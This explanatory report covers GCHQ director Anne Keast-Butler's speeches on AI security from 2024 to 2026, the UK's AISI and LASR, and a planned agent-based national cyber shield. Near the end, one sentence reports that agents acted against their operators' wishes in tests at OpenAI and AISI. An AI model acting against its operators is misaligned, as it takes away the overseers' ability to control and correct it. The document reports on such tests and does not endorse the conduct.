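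AISI and LASR have since become easier to tell apart. In March 2025 AISI opened a fund for researchers and non-profit groups around the world. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* reports grants of up to £200,000 and lists safeguards against misuse, control, alignment and resilience as priorities. LASR also studies safeguards, but alignment is not one of its three research areas, and only LASR has a commercial purpose. The nearest thing to an official answer on duplication is that AISI is one of LASR's partners. This gives them a way to coordinate, but does not show how well they do so.

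LASR is fairly open about its events and calls. It held its first public evenings in London, Manchester and Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters. AISI is more open about results, and has published test findings and an account of its own failed test. Some of the difference comes from LASR's structure, because academics publish under their universities' names and readers may never learn that LASR funded the work. The difference means that GCHQ's partnership with LASR has left less public evidence of actual work than the NCSC's cooperation with AISI, even though the partnership is more formal.

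LASR is also small. The £15.2 million announced by May 2025 is less than a quarter of what AISI receives in one year, and it is spread across many institutions. Collyer said that a few British universities have huge supercomputers while many equally talented academics lack the computing power for AI security research. Large companies could supply some of that computing power, which is one reason for LASR to want more partners like Cisco.

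## What Anne Keast-Butler has said about AI security and these bodies

Keast-Butler has spoken publicly about AI every year since 2024, mostly about threats and GCHQ's own plans. She named neither AISI nor LASR in her two main speeches, at the CYBERUK conference in May 2024 and at Bletchley Park in May 2026. In 2025 she joined a LASR discussion in San Francisco, but the published account does not quote her.

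### CYBERUK, May 2024

Keast-Butler spoke in Birmingham on 14 May 2024 at CYBERUK, the government's main cyber security conference. She said that generative AI was advancing exponentially and had surprised even the people leading its development, then gave GCHQ three aims (Keast-Butler, 2024, *CYBERUK 2024*).

The first aim was to help ensure that developers build "security and safety" into AI. The second was to understand how adversaries use, or plan to use, AI to cause harm. A timeline in the NCSC's annual review (2024) includes an early example of each: guidelines for developing AI systems securely, published in November 2023, and an assessment two months later of how AI would change cyber attacks over the following two years. The third aim was to use AI in GCHQ's own work, which Keast-Butler said it was already doing at every stage of intelligence and security work.

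The first aim is closest to AISI's purpose, and she was on its advisory board at the time, but she did not say which organisations GCHQ would work through. Her not mentioning LASR is insignificant, because the government did not launch it until six months later. It is slightly more surprising that she left out AISI, which had been open for half a year, but she was speaking to cyber security professionals and began with ransomware, which she called the most acute cyber threat to British organisations.

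All her examples of harm from AI involved people misusing it. Offenders were making more severe child abuse material, fraudsters were writing convincing phishing emails, and others were improving ransomware or spreading disinformation. In response, GCHQ was using intelligence to prevent fraud and carrying out cyber operations to remove abuse material. Such operational work against criminals is not the job of either AISI or LASR.

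She also said Britain wanted to engage with China on AI safety, climate change and safe trade. In the same speech she called China "the epoch-defining challenge" and said GCHQ devoted more resources to it than to any other mission. But she thought it mattered that China had signed the declaration on AI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The two positions are compatible, because countries that spy on each other can still share an interest in preventing an AI disaster.

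In her foreword to the NCSC review, Keast-Butler discusses AI only in general terms, as a technology that improves lives and also helps attackers. She wrote that making Britain the safest place to live and work online was a mission for the whole of GCHQ as well as the NCSC. That gives some support to describing the NCSC's work as GCHQ's, although she was describing a shared purpose and not who does which task.

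### The LASR roundtable in San Francisco

LASR held a roundtable at the RSA Conference, a large cyber security event, in spring 2025. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025) calls GCHQ "a key strategic partner of LASR" and lists what the organisers took from the discussion.

Most of the points were commercial. Companies needed to learn sooner what national security agencies want. Investment in AI security was nearly doubling each year, yet few organisations were using the resulting products. Governments could increase demand through what they buy and the standards they set.

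Plexal also described LASR and AISI as "technical convenors" that can steer research money towards real uses and bring different experts together on hard problems. The description suits LASR well but AISI less so, because AISI funds some outside research but mainly tests models.

Plexal attributes none of these points to Keast-Butler and quotes only its own executive Saj Huq, who hosted the discussion, so it would be wrong to quote her as calling AISI a technical convenor. The point about technical convenors has the heading "A mix of minds", a phrase Keast-Butler used at CYBERUK and again in 2026. She may well have said it during the discussion, but Huq used it too, and her using the phrase would not show that she agreed with the text under the heading.

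### Predict Europe, October 2025

Keast-Butler spoke about AI in more detail at Predict Europe, a conference in London, on 22 October 2025. The Record's *UK facing ‘most contested and complex’ threat in decades, warns GCHQ director* (2025) reports that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 staff all had access to large language models by then. She again gave three priorities: making analysts more productive, building new AI systems to be "secure by design", and understanding how adversaries use AI.

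She also asked where GCHQ must keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in a decision before a system acts, and where it could remove people. She expected automation to help overall, because computers notice anomalies that people miss. But she thought progress would be "bumpy", because attackers would sometimes get ahead by using tools that GCHQ's ethical rules did not allow.

The Record does not report her mentioning AISI, LASR or Beaumont's move that autumn.

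### The Annual Lecture, May 2026

At GCHQ's first Annual Lecture, held at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, Keast-Butler recalled that world leaders and technology companies had met there for the first AI Safety Summit. She said that since then companies had released models ever faster, agents had become more sophisticated and systems had gained autonomy. The full text of the lecture is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

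Keast-Butler did not mention AISI at this point, although it opened in the same month as the summit. CyberScoop's coverage of the lecture mentions AISI, but as background from the reporter.

Keast-Butler warned that the latest frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technology that society uses every day. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* links her warning to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software. Attackers can use such a flaw to break in if they find it before the company repairs it, so she wanted businesses to act on the NCSC's advice at once.

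Keast-Butler called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" and said it also carries risks. As AI gains autonomy, she said, people have an "intergenerational duty" to harness it and secure it for good. If AI really is unstoppable, people can choose how to use and protect it but cannot halt its development. She gave no argument that it is unstoppable. Parliament's business committee later complained that Britain lacks a "power to stop", and seems less ready to rule out halting AI development.

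### The cyber defence blueprint

Keast-Butler's main announcement in the lecture was that GCHQ had developed a blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability, which would use AI agents to defend the country at "machine speed". The Stack noted that she gave few details.

Computer Weekly links the blueprint to the "national cyber shield" that Dan Jarvis, then security minister, had announced in April. The plan is for agents to identify threats to essential services such as energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, and for the system to be running within five years. The government also wants AI that can find and fix software flaws. Jarvis said the state could not protect its essential systems just by buying ready-made products.

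The programme has a page in the NCSC's 2026 annual review. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as building "agentic detection, analysis and response".

Suppose an intruder enters a water company's network at three in the morning with a stolen password and starts looking for the pump controls. One AI agent might detect the unusual login. Another could compare it with activity elsewhere and work out what the intruder wants, and a third could then disable the account. Staff can do all of this, but probably not quickly enough if the intruder is also using agents.

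The same speed makes mistakes more dangerous. If the agents misjudged an engineer's emergency repair, they could lock out the person keeping the water running. Keast-Butler's question about where to keep a human in the loop is much harder to answer here than in an intelligence agency's office work. She did not say in the lecture which actions would need a person's approval.

Keast-Butler presented the blueprint as GCHQ's own work and gave neither AISI nor LASR a part in it. LASR's research is still relevant because a national defence system made of agents would need the authentication and data protection that LASR's 2025 call covered.

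### GCHQ's partnerships with AI companies

Keast-Butler also mentioned GCHQ's "new partnerships with frontier AI labs" as one example in a list that included research in Manchester and support for start-ups. She did not name the labs or say what the partnerships cover.

Keast-Butler gave the general purpose of GCHQ's work with industry and academia, which is to bring new technology into the intelligence agencies and, in return, use GCHQ's knowledge of threats to make products more secure. An AI company might therefore supply GCHQ with a model and get advice on protecting it from theft. According to ThePrint's text, GCHQ was "embedding frontier AI deeper" into its operations to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and search large amounts of data.

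Some of the partnerships may also contribute to the cyber shield. Computer Weekly reports that the Cabinet Office asked leading AI companies to help the government develop AI-powered defences.

The partnerships give GCHQ contact with these companies that is separate from AISI's. AISI depends on the same companies, so the two organisations have a reason to coordinate. Keast-Butler did not say whether they do, or whether GCHQ's partnerships involve any testing. There is also no sign that the partnerships are part of LASR.

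### What changed between the two speeches

Keast-Butler's 2026 lecture still reflected GCHQ's three aims of 2024, though she no longer listed them together. She wanted developers to build in security, warned about hostile states and criminals, and said GCHQ used AI "responsibly and ethically".

Keast-Butler's message on cyber security became much more urgent. In 2024 she asked company boards to make it a priority. By October 2025, GCHQ and the government had written to hundreds of chief executives about it. In 2026 she wanted businesses to take "immediate action now" and society to make cyber security "ten times more urgent". She also said Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" to stay ahead in technology and data.

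Press reports sharpened some of Keast-Butler's remarks. *The U.K.'s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the narrowing window into a headline about China and Russia, though Keast-Butler had named neither country in that sentence. Newsday reported her as saying that the West risked losing the conflict in cyberspace. The published text contains no such statement, though it is a fair reading of her mood.

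AI also became a larger part of the danger. In 2024 it mostly helped criminals do familiar things better, such as writing phishing emails. By 2026 it was exposing weaknesses in the software that everyone depends on, and GCHQ was planning to use AI agents in response.

Her remarks on China changed too. In 2026 she called it a "tech superpower" and spoke of its cyber operations, but did not repeat the idea of engaging with it on AI safety. Britain's government had changed since her earlier remarks, and the 2026 lecture had a different subject, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

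### Whether "safety" includes loss of control

In 2024, Keast-Butler wanted "security and safety" hardwired into AI development. In the 2026 lecture, she spoke of "hardwiring security into new technologies" and said "safety" only when naming the 2023 summit. The government had dropped "safety" from AISI's name in between. Her change of wording fits the renaming, but this may be a coincidence.

Keast-Butler did not define AI safety in either speech. Her examples in 2024 were all of misuse, which suggests she used the term narrowly. But the Bletchley declaration, which she praised in the same speech, covers problems of control as well as deliberate misuse, so she could easily have meant both when she spoke of AI safety as a subject for talks with China.

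She came closer to discussing loss of control in her 2026 lecture, when she twice mentioned the growing autonomy of AI systems. The duty to "harness and secure" them could mean keeping attackers out, controlling the systems themselves, or both. She did not describe an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. Agents did so in tests at OpenAI and AISI two months after the lecture, so the lecture is weak evidence of how seriously she takes the problem now.

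Her comments on 2 December 2026, which Martin reports, were about Chichester's new job and GCHQ's technology in general. Her message in the annual review of the NCSC (2026) is the place to look for her more recent views on cyber security. The review covers the year to the end of August, which includes the period of those incidents.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave a stronger warning that week, in Doha on 5 December. She, not Keast-Butler, is the "British spy chief" in SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026).
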